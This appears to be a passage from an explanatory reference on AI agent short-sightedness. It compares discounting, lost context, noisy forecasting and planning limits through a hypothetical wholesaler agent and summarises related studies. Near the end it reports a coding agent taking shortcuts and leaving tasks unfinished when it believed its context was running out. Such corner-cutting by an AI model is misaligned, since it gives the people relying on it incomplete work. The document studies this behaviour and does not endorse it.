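| Qwen3-4B, switching points, median | 0.018 | $195 | Ships in full |
| Qwen3-8B, switching points, median | 0.057 | $111 | Ships in full |
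| Qwen3-4B, switching points, mean | 0.076 | $91 | Ships short |
| Qwen3-8B, switching points, mean | 0.084 | $85 | Ships short |

All the questionnaire estimates of models' discount rates, including those for the heroin role, were below 0.005. At 0.005, the $300 loss is still worth about $261 today, so this rate cannot explain taking $100 now. The agent would prefer the $100 only if the loss were smaller than $115 or more than 400 days away.

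The switching points are harder to interpret. For Qwen3-4B, the mean k is thirty times the questionnaire estimate, and the gap between the mean and the median shows that a few extreme answers pull the mean up. When the model reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. In the addiction role, it preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, and it gave almost the same explanation both times.

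Qwen3-8B switched on only 8 of the 27 questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count a missing switch as extreme impatience, but a model that answers "later" at every amount also never switches. In the addiction role, Qwen3-8B once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. These results suggest more strongly that the small models lack a stable discount rate than that they have a steep one.

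### Whether models respect a deadline

A second test in the paper measured whether models take a stated deadline into account. Each of 30 models answered 960 prompts that offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also gave a deadline for the investment to pay off. When the deadline is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so choosing the larger sum is a planning mistake regardless of the model's discount rate.

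Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and a few others chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer were right less than half the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 50% because, at these deadlines, it nearly always took whichever option came first in the prompt. If the order had been fixed, it would have scored close to 100% or close to 0%, depending on whether the $20,000 was listed first or second.

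The paper attributes the Claude models' success to a simple cut-off, where they choose the short option for every deadline under ten years and the long option from ten years on. But the larger sum arrives after exactly ten years, so correct reasoning produces the same cut-off. There is better evidence that the smaller Claude models use a shortcut, because they began to choose according to the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years, while Opus 4.7 did not.

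The prompts without a deadline are a better measure of patience. Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88%. GPT-5.4 chose it more often when it was larger, taking $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and $300,000 or more every time. An agent that discounts hyperbolically is indifferent between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years when k is about 0.0015 per day. GPT-5.4's choices therefore fit a k in that region, close to the questionnaire estimates for Claude and Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 55% of the time overall, but 94% when that sum was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. It mostly picked whichever option came second, so these choices can't be used to estimate its discount rate.

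### Looking for time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce these choices. Their most direct method, activation patching, starts with two nearly identical prompts that lead to different choices, such as the investment prompts with and without the eight-month deadline. They copy the model's internal state at one layer from the first run into the second and see whether the choice changes. This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35 of the model's 36, with an especially strong effect in the attention part of layer 24.

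Within those layers, the model's internal states arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. The states for the two choices still overlapped at the end of the user's message but had separated by the start of the model's reply. So the model represents how far away something is before it chooses an option. However, the evidence is more about stated deadlines than patience. When neither prompt gave a deadline, patching had a weaker and narrower effect, and the researchers had only ten such pairs of prompts. The same layers also carried information about errors in a chain of arithmetic, so they don't represent only time.

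The researchers then tried to change the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it runs. They computed the vector from the average difference between long-term and immediate choices in 300 pairs of texts. At its best setting, in layer 22, it made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to immediate ones. Slightly stronger steering degraded the model's writing. The test measured the probability of the two answers on 20 held-out prompts. It did not estimate k before and after steering, so the vector may have made the model favour long-term language without changing how it trades money against delay.

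### Do answers about money predict what an agent does?

All these rates come from short questions that state both sums and both delays. The wholesaler's agent, by contrast, has to connect an old email with a packing decision, predict what the customer will do and estimate what that is worth in money. There are several reasons to doubt that a questionnaire measures the discount rate the agent would use.

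A model's answers to these tests may not predict how it acts as an agent. The questionnaire asks what the model would prefer for itself, and the Qwen3 models answered as a person with average finances. An agent that works for a company could apply a different rate to the company's profit. All the tests also offer gains, whereas the agent faces a later loss. A model that recognises a textbook experiment may simply give the textbook answer. The trading agents described earlier show that a model can give a good answer without acting on it. They named the correct goal but kept the wrong stocks.

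Another problem is that a questionnaire measures discounting per calendar day. If a low γ in training caused the short-sightedness, the discounting would apply per step or per call. A model could then give patient answers about delays of months but still steeply discount anything 500 calls away.

Forced choices do carry over to freer answers to some extent. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices which outcomes a model valued most, then asked it open questions about the same outcomes. The largest models named their highest-valued outcome more than 60% of the time. But these were single questions, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn and agentic settings to future work.

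The low questionnaire rates are still evidence against steep discounting as the default explanation when a capable model acts short-sightedly. For discounting to explain the short shipment, the agent's k would have to be more than ten times as high at work as in any of the questionnaire results. A badly designed training reward could raise a particular agent's k that much, but the questionnaire results give no reason to expect it. They also can't replace testing the agent on the task itself.

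### What the discounting account predicts

An agent that discounts steeply responds to how large the loss is and how far away it is. The table shows what three versions of the wholesaler's agent would do. Two have the steep rates used earlier. The third learned in episodes that ended after twenty days, and it gives no weight to anything more than twenty days away. All three have read the warning and use it.

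| Change to the wholesaler's case | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | No weight after day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ships short | Ships short | Ships short |
| Loss arrives after 1 day instead of 30 | Ships in full | Ships in full | Ships in full |
| Loss grows from $300 to $3,000 | Ships in full | Ships in full | Ships short |
| Saving and loss both arrive 30 days later | Ships short | Ships in full | Indifferent |
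| More text between the email and the decision | Ships short | Ships short | Ships short |
| Harness restates the warning | Ships short | Ships short | Ships short |

The last two rows follow from the formulas. D(t) depends only on the time between the decision and the loss, so as long as the agent still uses the email fully, it makes no difference whether it read the email an hour ago or three weeks ago.

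The account also predicts how large a later loss must be to make the agent give up a $100 saving. The break-even loss is $100 / D(t). For the exponential agent, it is $167 at ten days, $466 at thirty and about $2,170 at sixty. For the hyperbolic agent, it is $200, $400 and $700. If no single value of γ or k fits all three delays, or if the fitted value changes with the order in which the options appear, the agent is not applying one discount function. Its choices may only look like discounting because it has poor information about the future.

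A discount rate that came from γ, the discount factor used in training, would also apply per call rather than per day. One way to test for this is to keep a loss thirty days away while doubling the number of calls the agent makes each day. An agent that discounts per call would then give the loss less weight, while one that discounts by the calendar would give it the same weight.

A developer would hope to find reasoning in the trace that mentions the $300 and sets it aside because it is a month off. That would be good evidence that the agent had the warning, but weaker evidence that the delay decided its choice, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its answer. In one questionnaire run, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later".

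## Why is watching an agent's choices not enough to tell the two apart?

The wholesaler's agent ships short when the $100 it saves is more than D(30) × L, the loss it expects after discounting. From that choice, a researcher can infer only that the product is below $100. The researcher could measure the product by repeating the decision with smaller and smaller savings. Suppose the agent switches to shipping in full once the saving falls below $64. An agent that expects to lose $300 and has a daily discount factor of 0.95 would switch at that point, but so would an agent that doesn't discount at all and expects to lose only $64 because it lacks good information.

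Measuring the agent at many delays does not necessarily help, because poor information about the future can produce an entire discount curve.

### A patient agent whose forecasts are noisy

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017, revised 2022) describes an agent that does not discount the future but can only estimate what a future event will be worth.

Let u be the true value of an event t days away. The agent simulates the event and gets a signal s, which equals u plus a random error with mean zero and variance σₜ². It also has a prior, which is its general experience that events of this kind are worth μ on average, with variance σᵤ². The best estimate combines the two and relies more on whichever has the smaller variance:

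estimate = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + σₜ²/σᵤ²)

With an exact forecast, D(t) is 1 and the agent relies entirely on the signal. As the error grows, D(t) falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the prior mean. If the prior mean is zero, the average estimate over many forecasts is D(t) × u, which is also the formula for a discounted value.

The shape of the curve depends on how the error grows. If its variance grows linearly with delay, so that σₜ² = σ²t, then

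D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = σ²/σᵤ²

α is the error variance added per day of delay, divided by the variance of the true values. The formula is the hyperbolic discount function with α in place of k. With α at 0.1 per day, an event ten days away gets half its full weight, and one thirty days away gets a quarter. The wholesaler's agent would on average value the $300 loss at $75, as would the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1. The model can also produce exponential discounting, but only if the error variance grows exponentially, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson call heroic.

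They also prove that more data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. They imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows how often the agent chooses the earlier reward at each delay and fits a standard discounting model with some randomness in the choices. The scientist's estimate matches D(t) (scaled so that the present has a weight of 1), and the fitted model predicts every choice frequency exactly. The agent also reverses its plans as a decision approaches, so a reversal does not prove hyperbolic preferences.

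The match holds only on average, and individual forecasts vary widely. If the true values have a standard deviation of $300 and α is 0.1, the error at thirty days has a standard deviation of about $520. The wholesaler's agent would then ship short about 58% of the time.

Noise is easier to spot when the prior mean isn't zero. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would do 2 units of harm and hitting the hole would do 4, but most potholes do about 1, and this one is hard to make out. If the error variance is nine times the variance of the true harm, the driver's average estimate is 1.3, so the driver stays on course and hits the hole.

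Suppose likewise that the wholesaler's agent has learned that short deliveries cost $120 on average. At thirty days, it would estimate the $300 loss at $165 and ship in full. It would estimate a $40 loss at $100, and that estimate would rise further with more delay. A discount function can't produce this, because it never gives a loss more weight for being further away.

### How a noisy forecast differs from a missing warning

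Both the noisy forecaster and the agent that has lost the customer's email can be perfectly patient, and both rely on general experience. Losing the email is the extreme case, in which D(t) is 0 and the agent has only its prior. A noisy forecast still depends partly on the true loss. If that loss grows to $3,000 and the prior mean is zero, the noisy forecaster's average estimate rises from $75 to $750, while the estimate of the agent without the email does not change.

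Another difference is that forecast noise grows with the time until the outcome, while the risk of losing the email grows with the time since it arrived. In Gabaix and Laibson's main model, the agent's memory makes no difference because its newest signal already contains everything useful in the earlier ones. The wholesaler's agent, by contrast, received its only signal three weeks ago and can't recover it by thinking again.

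A second version of their model is closer to lost context. In this version, the value of a future event is the sum of N components, but the agent considers only n of them and gives the event a weight of n/N. Suppose a loss has 20 components, tracing one of them through one day takes one step, and the agent can take 150 steps. It can trace all 20 over seven days but only 5 over thirty, so a loss thirty days away has a weight of 0.25. The customer's threat could be one of the omitted components, but the agent would omit it because the event is far ahead, regardless of how old the email is.

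Gabaix and Laibson list several predictions that separate noisy forecasts from a true preference for the present. The table applies them to the wholesaler and adds the case of a missing warning.

| Change | Noisy forecasts | Steep discounting | Warning missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time to reason before the decision | More patient | No change | Little change |
| Better records of how similar customers reacted | More patient | No change | More patient if the records point to a loss |
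| Saving and loss both ten times larger | More patient, because a careful forecast is worth more | No change | No change |
| Offer of a rule that binds its later choices | Declines unless paid | A hyperbolic agent that foresees its reversals may accept | Declines unless paid |
| A loss smaller than the prior average moves further away | Counts for more | Counts for less | No effect |

The supporting evidence comes from studies of people, who chose more patiently when they had an extra hour to think before dividing a chore between now and later, and less patiently under mental load. Discount rates measured in one area of life correlate only weakly with those measured in another, which is another reason to doubt that money questionnaires can predict how an agent treats customers. For an AI agent, though, extra reasoning is an ambiguous test. It made Qwen3-8B more patient in the addiction role,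 but apparently through imitation rather than better forecasting.

### When a warning survives only some of the time

The next calculation is this reference's own, with a survival rate chosen for illustration. Suppose that the wholesaler's agent is perfectly patient, and that the customer's warning has a 95% chance of surviving each day of truncation and compaction. After thirty days the chance that it is still in the prompt is

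0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Without the warning, the agent expects no loss, so its average weight on the $300 is about 0.21. An agent with perfect recall and a γ of 0.95 gives the same weight to a $300 loss thirty days away.

Individual runs can reveal a difference between the two agents that the average hides. If 1,000 copies of the forgetful agent were asked how much they would pay to avoid the loss, about 215 would answer $300 and 785 would answer $0, for an average of $64. Every copy of the discounter would answer $64. With a saving of $100 on offer, the forgetful agent ships in full in about a fifth of runs, and the discounter never does. The difference could be less clear if the forgetful agent kept a vague summary, such as "customer unhappy about delivery", because it might then give the loss a weight in between.

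Other patterns of loss resemble other discount functions. If some warnings are much more likely to be lost than others, they disappear first, so the average weight falls quickly and then slowly. When the daily risk of loss follows an exponential distribution with mean k across warnings, the average weight after t days is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

| How the warning is lost | Average weight after t days | Discounter with the same weights |
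|---|---|---|
| The same 5% risk every day | 0.95ᵗ | Exponential, γ = 0.95 |
| A risk that varies between warnings, about 10% a day on average | 1/(1 + 0.1t) | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 |
| A sliding window that holds twenty days of text | 1 up to day 20, then 0 | Agent trained in episodes that ended after twenty days |

So the shape of the curve does not reveal the cause. A close hyperbolic fit of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o could come from discounting, from noisy forecasts or, in an agent with a long history, from warnings that vary in how well they survive compaction. (Lost context can't explain GPT-4o's own fit, because the model was answering short, self-contained questions.)

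### Longer tasks raise both distances at once

In the table above, t is the age of the warning for the forgetful agent and the delay before the loss for the discounter. In the wholesaler's original case, the email is 21 days old and the loss is 30 days away, so the forgetful agent's average weight would be 0.34 and the discounter's weight would be 0.21. The two weights are equal only when the age and the delay are equal, but both fall whenever the age and the delay rise together.

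The time since a warning and the time until its consequence usually increase together. Suppose a test puts a warning at the start of a task, a decision in the middle and the consequence at the end. In a 20-day version, the decision comes ten days after the warning and ten days before the loss, and both agents give the loss an average weight of 0.60. In a 60-day version, both gaps are thirty days and both weights are 0.21. Either agent would make more short-sighted choices as the task got longer. So would a noisy forecaster, and a planner that searches a fixed number of steps ahead would start to fail at some length. A finding that agents act more short-sightedly on longer tasks is therefore compatible with every proposed explanation.

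Logs from real work have the same problem. A customer tends to state its terms when it signs a contract and act on them at renewal, so long contracts combine old warnings with distant consequences.

The age of information naturally varies somewhat independently of the delay before consequences, because age depends on how much text the agent has processed as well as on the calendar. The email may drop out of a sliding window after ten days in a busy month and after forty in a quiet one, while the customer's reaction takes thirty days in both. But comparing the two months is unreliable because the wholesaler is also more likely to be short of stock in a busy month, which gives the agent another reason to ship short. An experiment that sets age and delay independently would be a cleaner test.

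### What economists must assume to measure a discount factor

Economists face a version of this problem when they estimate patience from behaviour, such as a firm's timing in replacing a machine. They model a decision-maker who repeatedly picks one of several options, knows how each changes the situation and weighs later payoffs by a discount factor. They observe the situations and how often the decision-maker picks each option in them. Rust showed in 1994 that these data can't determine the discount factor without further assumptions.

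Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much an agent's choices leave undetermined. For any discount factor, any distribution for the random part of the payoffs and any payoffs for one reference option, exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data perfectly. They credit Manski with a special case, in which a decision-maker who ignores the future completely can reproduce the behaviour of any forward-looking one.

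At least three explanations could fit the agent that switched at a saving of $64. It may give the $300 loss a weight of 0.21. It may give the future no weight but dislike breaking an order as much as losing $64 immediately. Or it may be perfectly patient and value short shipments in themselves at $236, since 64 + 236 = 300. Training can give a language model preferences like these, such as a tendency to keep agreements, and an instruction to maximise profit does not rule them out.

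The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, which means finding two situations that differ in their future consequences but not in their present payoffs. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, give an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs until the year's spending reached $2,510, then paid the full cost until it reached $5,726. A prescription therefore cost the patient the same whether spending so far was $1,000 or $2,400. Near the threshold late in the year, a forward-looking patient would cut back before reaching it, while a myopic patient would cut back only afterwards. For the wholesaler, the equivalent is two customers who react differently next month to a short shipment that saves the same $100 today.

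Even this may leave more than one possible discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar get a single one by restricting the difference in value between two whole sequences of choices, but that restriction is hard to justify in practice. Abbring and Daljord restrict only the immediate payoffs, and they prove that this generally narrows the discount factor to a finite list once values very close to 1 are set aside. In one of their numerical examples, with three situations and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data exactly. A decision-maker who cares little about a large future difference can make the same choices as one who cares a lot about a small difference. The list shrinks to one value in special cases, such as replacing a bus engine, where the replacement resets the mileage to zero. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) also reach a single value, by assuming a specific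 mathematical form for the payoffs.

All of this assumes that the decision-maker knows what its options lead to. Magnac and Thesmar call this assumption "perfect expectations" and describe it as quite strong. An agent that has lost its context violates it. A patient who never read the insurance terms would also keep spending until the threshold, and would look myopic. In Magnac and Thesmar's formula, the discount factor is the change in choices divided by the change in expected future value. If an agent with a true discount factor of 0.99 registered only half of the future difference, the estimate would be about 0.5, and you could not tell from the estimate alone that the cause was missing knowledge.

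### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Some researchers have dropped the assumption that the agent's knowledge is correct and tried to estimate its beliefs and patience together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated people looking for lunch on a small map. One person heads for a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this, because the donut becomes more tempting up close. But the donut shop has another branch closer to where the person started, so the person may have wanted a donut all along and not known that the closer branch was open.

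When 31 people explained this path without being told what the walker knew or liked, they suggested false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The researchers' model ranked the explanations similarly. In another experiment, participants who had seen earlier trips to the café and been told that the walker knew the area rated temptation highest. The path was the same, but the extra information about knowledge and preferences shifted their judgement towards discounting.

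The model can do this because its designers gave it a list of possible agents. Each has its own tastes, initial beliefs, discount rate and amount of randomness, and every value within set limits starts out equally likely. The model then calculates how probable each agent is, given the path. It can't identify a cause that is missing from the list. The list includes agents that start with false beliefs and agents that discount hyperbolically, but none that learn a fact and later forget it.

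Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where no such list is available. They split an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. A greedy planner, which considers only the immediate reward, can also explain any behaviour if the reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A far-sighted investor's choices therefore also fit a completely myopic agent that is rewarded for each investment at the moment it makes it.

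Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out contrived ones like this one, because they are among the shortest to write down. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help either. An assumption about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable mistake, which they call a normative assumption, does help. Part of their argument is informal, since an explanation's complexity depends on the language it is written in, but the basic result can be proved in two lines.

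The opposite restriction is to assume the goal and infer the beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that does this. If an agent's utility is known and it adapts nearly optimally to every local change in its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to that utility. In the wholesaler example, a developer who knew that the agent maximised undiscounted profit could work out the loss it expected from its switching point of $64. But the developer can't assume that the agent doesn't discount, because that is what they are trying to find out.

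Some choices don't help an observer judge how patient an agent is. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), a neural network learned to predict simulated agents by watching them. When agents could not see their surroundings, their behaviour did not reveal their preferences, so the network fell back on its prior. It also could not distinguish agents that saw a 7 × 7 area from agents that saw a 9 × 9 area, because they behaved too similarly. Likewise, observing a thousand short shipments made after the email has gone would not narrow the estimate of γ.

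The ambiguity matters because the two causes lead to different behaviour when conditions change, such as the size of the context window. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides its behaviour.

Unlike economists, developers of AI agents can read the prompt, restore the email and run the same decision again. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the agent's responses to edited prompts are also behaviour that needs interpreting. But the test replaces a broad assumption about the agent's goals with a narrower one, that restoring the email changes what the agent knows and not how patient it is. The narrower assumption is easier to defend, but a careless edit can make it false. A single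 sentence can shift a model's time horizon, as the eight-month deadline did for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so a restored warning that also stresses next month's profit would change both the agent's knowledge and its patience.

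## What else makes an agent act short-sightedly?

If a developer restores the customer's email and the wholesaler's agent still ships an incomplete order, lost context is an unlikely cause, but there are other possibilities besides steep discounting. The agent may not foresee the shortcut's consequences, or it may reach the right conclusion but not act on it. It may also expect its run to end soon, or doubt that the loss will ever happen.

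### The agent scores only the next step

An agent without lookahead compares its options only by how good each looks immediately, even though it has the facts and would care about a later loss if it foresaw it. Wang, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), using a setting with nothing to forget and no uncertainty. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links connect people, places and things. An agent started at something named in the question and followed one link at a time towards the answer. Every graph contained at least one route to the answer.

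The researchers kept the model fixed (Llama 3.1 8B by default) and changed only the method of choosing links. The single-step method took the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search kept the eight best partial routes, ranked by the sum of the same scores. The lookahead method simulated each option two steps ahead. The researchers also labeled a first move a trap if it had one of the highest immediate scores but led somewhere much worse than another available move, such as a region with no route to the answer.

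| Method | Fell for a trap on the first move | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 possible routes of up to three steps before each move. A language model scores each whole route, and FLARE credits each first move with the scores of the routes that began with it. The agent then takes one step and plans again. Averaged over four models and two agent frameworks, FLARE raised accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8% on one set of questions, which typically need two to four links, and from 78.2% to 89.9% on an easier set.

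In another test, the researchers forced the first move. All the methods they compared did equally well after a correct move, and all failed after a trap. Some of those failures were unavoidable because the trap put the answer out of reach. The successes are more informative because they suggest that the single-step agent could finish the task and that its main mistake was the first move.

Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. Their proof needs only two options, neither of which pays anything at first. Option a has the higher score but leads nowhere, while option b leads to a reward of M one step later. The agent takes a and gets nothing, and M can be as large as you like. Simulating one more step solves this case, but a deeper planner fails in the same way when the reward lies beyond its depth. If a task has H steps, the planner looks k steps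 ahead and no single reward exceeds R, its worst-case loss is at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 31 steps and a lookahead of five, that is five rewards of size R.

The proof depends on a score that contains no information about what comes later. A model that learned in training that short deliveries drive customers away might give them a low score from the start, and choosing by score would then be far-sighted. The paper equates step-by-step reasoning with the single-step method, but the researchers' software makes this method greedy. An agent that writes "this customer will cut its orders next month" before it chooses is already looking ahead. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think before acting completed 77.4% of tasks without a separate search. An agent with FLARE completed 77.8%,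 compared with 61.3% without it.

I'm therefore cautious about applying the graph results to the wholesaler. They come from an 8-billion-parameter model and others no newer than GPT-4o, in a world where software could simulate every move exactly. The traps also looked relevant to the question, whereas the short shipment pays $100. The experiment shows that scoring only the next step is enough to make a fully informed agent short-sighted, but not how often current agents choose this way.

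A developer could test whether the agent failed to look ahead by leaving the email in place and spelling out what it implies, that shipping short today will cost $300 in thirty days. If the agent now ships in full, it had probably failed to look ahead, because a steep discounter would still ship short. An agent that had overlooked the email would also start shipping in full, so the developer should first confirm that the agent's earlier reasoning mentioned the threat.

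### Planning a few steps ahead is different from discounting

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate several kinds of flawed decision-maker by altering the Bellman update, the standard rule for computing the value V of a situation from the values of those that can follow it. When each action has one known outcome, the rule is

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max over actions of [r + γ × Vᵢ(s′)]

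Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next situation. A rational planner uses a high γ and repeats the update until the values settle. One myopic version lowers γ. Another performs only h updates, so it gives rewards within h steps their normal weight and ignores everything later. The two versions are identical when γ is 0 and h is 1, because each then counts only the immediate reward.

In other cases, which agent is more patient depends on when the loss arrives. Suppose one agent has a γ of 0.95 per day, and another does not discount but plans only 20 days ahead. Each can save $100 now by shipping an order short, but will lose $150 in ten days if it does. The discounter values that loss at $90 and ships short, while the limited planner counts all $150 and ships in full. If the loss is instead $3,000 in thirty days, the discounter ships in full and the limited planner ships short,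 because it ignores anything that far away, like the agent trained in twenty-day episodes.

The kind of short-sightedness an observer assumes affects how well they can infer an agent's goals. Chan and colleagues had a program infer simulated people's goals from their behaviour. When the program treated systematically biased people as rational apart from random mistakes, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with somewhat wrong parameters.

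Some models keep the two quantities separate. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, modelled pairs of people playing a trust game over ten rounds. At round t, a player values its future as

V = Σ γ^(τ−t) × H(τ, t) × (expected reward at round τ)

H(τ, t) is 1 for rounds that the player takes into account and 0 for the rest. With γ fixed, the researchers could use a player's choices to estimate how far ahead that player plans. Earlier analyses had allowed only two rounds of planning because the calculation was demanding.

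A horizon that moves forward with the agent can also make the agent reverse its plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a reward once, at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next plans to wait one step for the 2/3. When that step arrives, the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it decides to wait again. The same thing happens at every step, so it never collects a reward. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.95 decides at the start to collect 4/5 at the fourth step, and does so.

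Lattimore and Hutter's theorem says that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if the weights it uses later are its original weights multiplied by a constant. Exponential weights meet this condition. A moving horizon doesn't, because a date's weight goes from 0 to 1 when it enters the window, and multiplying 0 by a constant can't give 1. They add that serious reversals seem rare in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games keep raising the reward for waiting.

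The direction of a reversal can help distinguish a limited planning horizon from hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the customer would react ten days after a short delivery and the agent plans 20 days ahead. Fifteen days before the shipment, the agent counts the saving but not the loss, so it plans to ship short. Five days before, it counts both and plans to ship in full. The hyperbolic agent described earlier switched the other way, from shipping in full to shipping short.

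### The agent names the right action and takes another

An agent can look ahead correctly, conclude that it should ship in full, and then place an order that ships short. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured it in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The model had 50 turns to earn as much as possible from a set of buttons with unknown average payouts. The researchers asked it to write out and apply a standard rule that scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for buttons it has seldom tried. Trying an unfamiliar button may earn a little less now but can increase earnings on every later turn.

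The model identified the best button under the rule in 87% of its written calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). But when the software tried every button once for it, the model performed nearly as well as the rule. So it seems to have had more trouble choosing untried options than acting on its conclusions in general.

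Smaller models may fail before this point. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and models of about 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the right button in 13.7% of steps. When it did, it pressed that button 41.6% of the time, not far above the one in three expected by chance.

There are several proposed mechanisms:

- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the gap to execution, because a model can write a correct algorithm and still fail to carry it out step by step.
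- *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that some tasks require an agent to choose at random with particular probabilities, which models do badly even when they know the probabilities.
- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found accurate estimates inside models playing strategic games, but the models earned less than the best response to those estimates would have earned.

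The first two causes do not easily explain the Gemma result. The calculation was already correct, and the rule picked out a single button, so there was nothing to randomise.

Reasoning before acting can almost close the gap between what a model judges correctly and what it does. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), models had to judge whether a task needed an external tool and then call one if it did. For the standard version of Qwen3-235B, the share of cases with correct judgement but wrong action was 42.58 percentage points higher than the share with wrong judgement but correct action. For the version that reasons first, the difference was 1.96 points.

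Newer models still show a gap in longer tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as a blocked port or a failing supplier. Each week, the model wrote an assessment of the situation and placed an order. Its skill score compared its costs with those of two programs. One reordered to a fixed stock level and ignored all the warning signs, and its costs defined a score of 0. The other received the same weekly reports as the model, calculated the probability of each problem and simulated about 200 futures before ordering, and its costs defined a score of 1.

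| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models noticed similar things but got very different results. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested but treated 104 units in transit as a reason not to order more, even though the congestion was delaying them. It finished with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but spent more on air freight, extra stock and fixed shipping rates than the response saved.

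The knowing-doing gap includes more than short-sightedness as defined here, because it also includes overspending on protection. Deb and Krishnan also found that when problems lasted a long time, 34 to 43% of the correctly diagnosed problem weeks ended in a shortage. These shortages aren't clear evidence of inaction, because for every model they were more common in the weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed, probably because severe problems are easier to detect. The comparison program was also given the exact probabilities that governed each problem, while the models had only a description in words. A model that correctly identifies a blocked port may still be unable to predict how long the blockage will last, so some of what the study counts as a failure to act could be poor forecasting.

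The gap between a model's reasoning and its decision can also cause delay instead of haste. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1 to 9.1% of cases, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its decision did not follow it. Often the guidelines allowed several treatments, and the model asked for more information when it could have chosen one.

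One sign that the wholesaler's agent fails to act on its own conclusions would be that it concludes "ship in full" in its trace and then immediately places an order that ships short. Steep discounting can leave a similar trace if the agent recognises what its instructions favour but gives the later loss little weight when it acts. Moving the loss to the next day would help to separate the two causes, because a discounter should then ship in full, while an agent that fails to carry out its conclusions may still ship short. The developer could also have the harness place the order given in the written conclusion, which would correct the slip without changing how the agent weighs the future.

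### The agent expects its run to end

An agent that believes it is about to run out of tokens has a reason to prefer work it can finish quickly. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed this when it rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. As the context window filled, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. When it thought the window was nearly full, it sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even when much of the window was still free. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and added forceful instructions to counter it.

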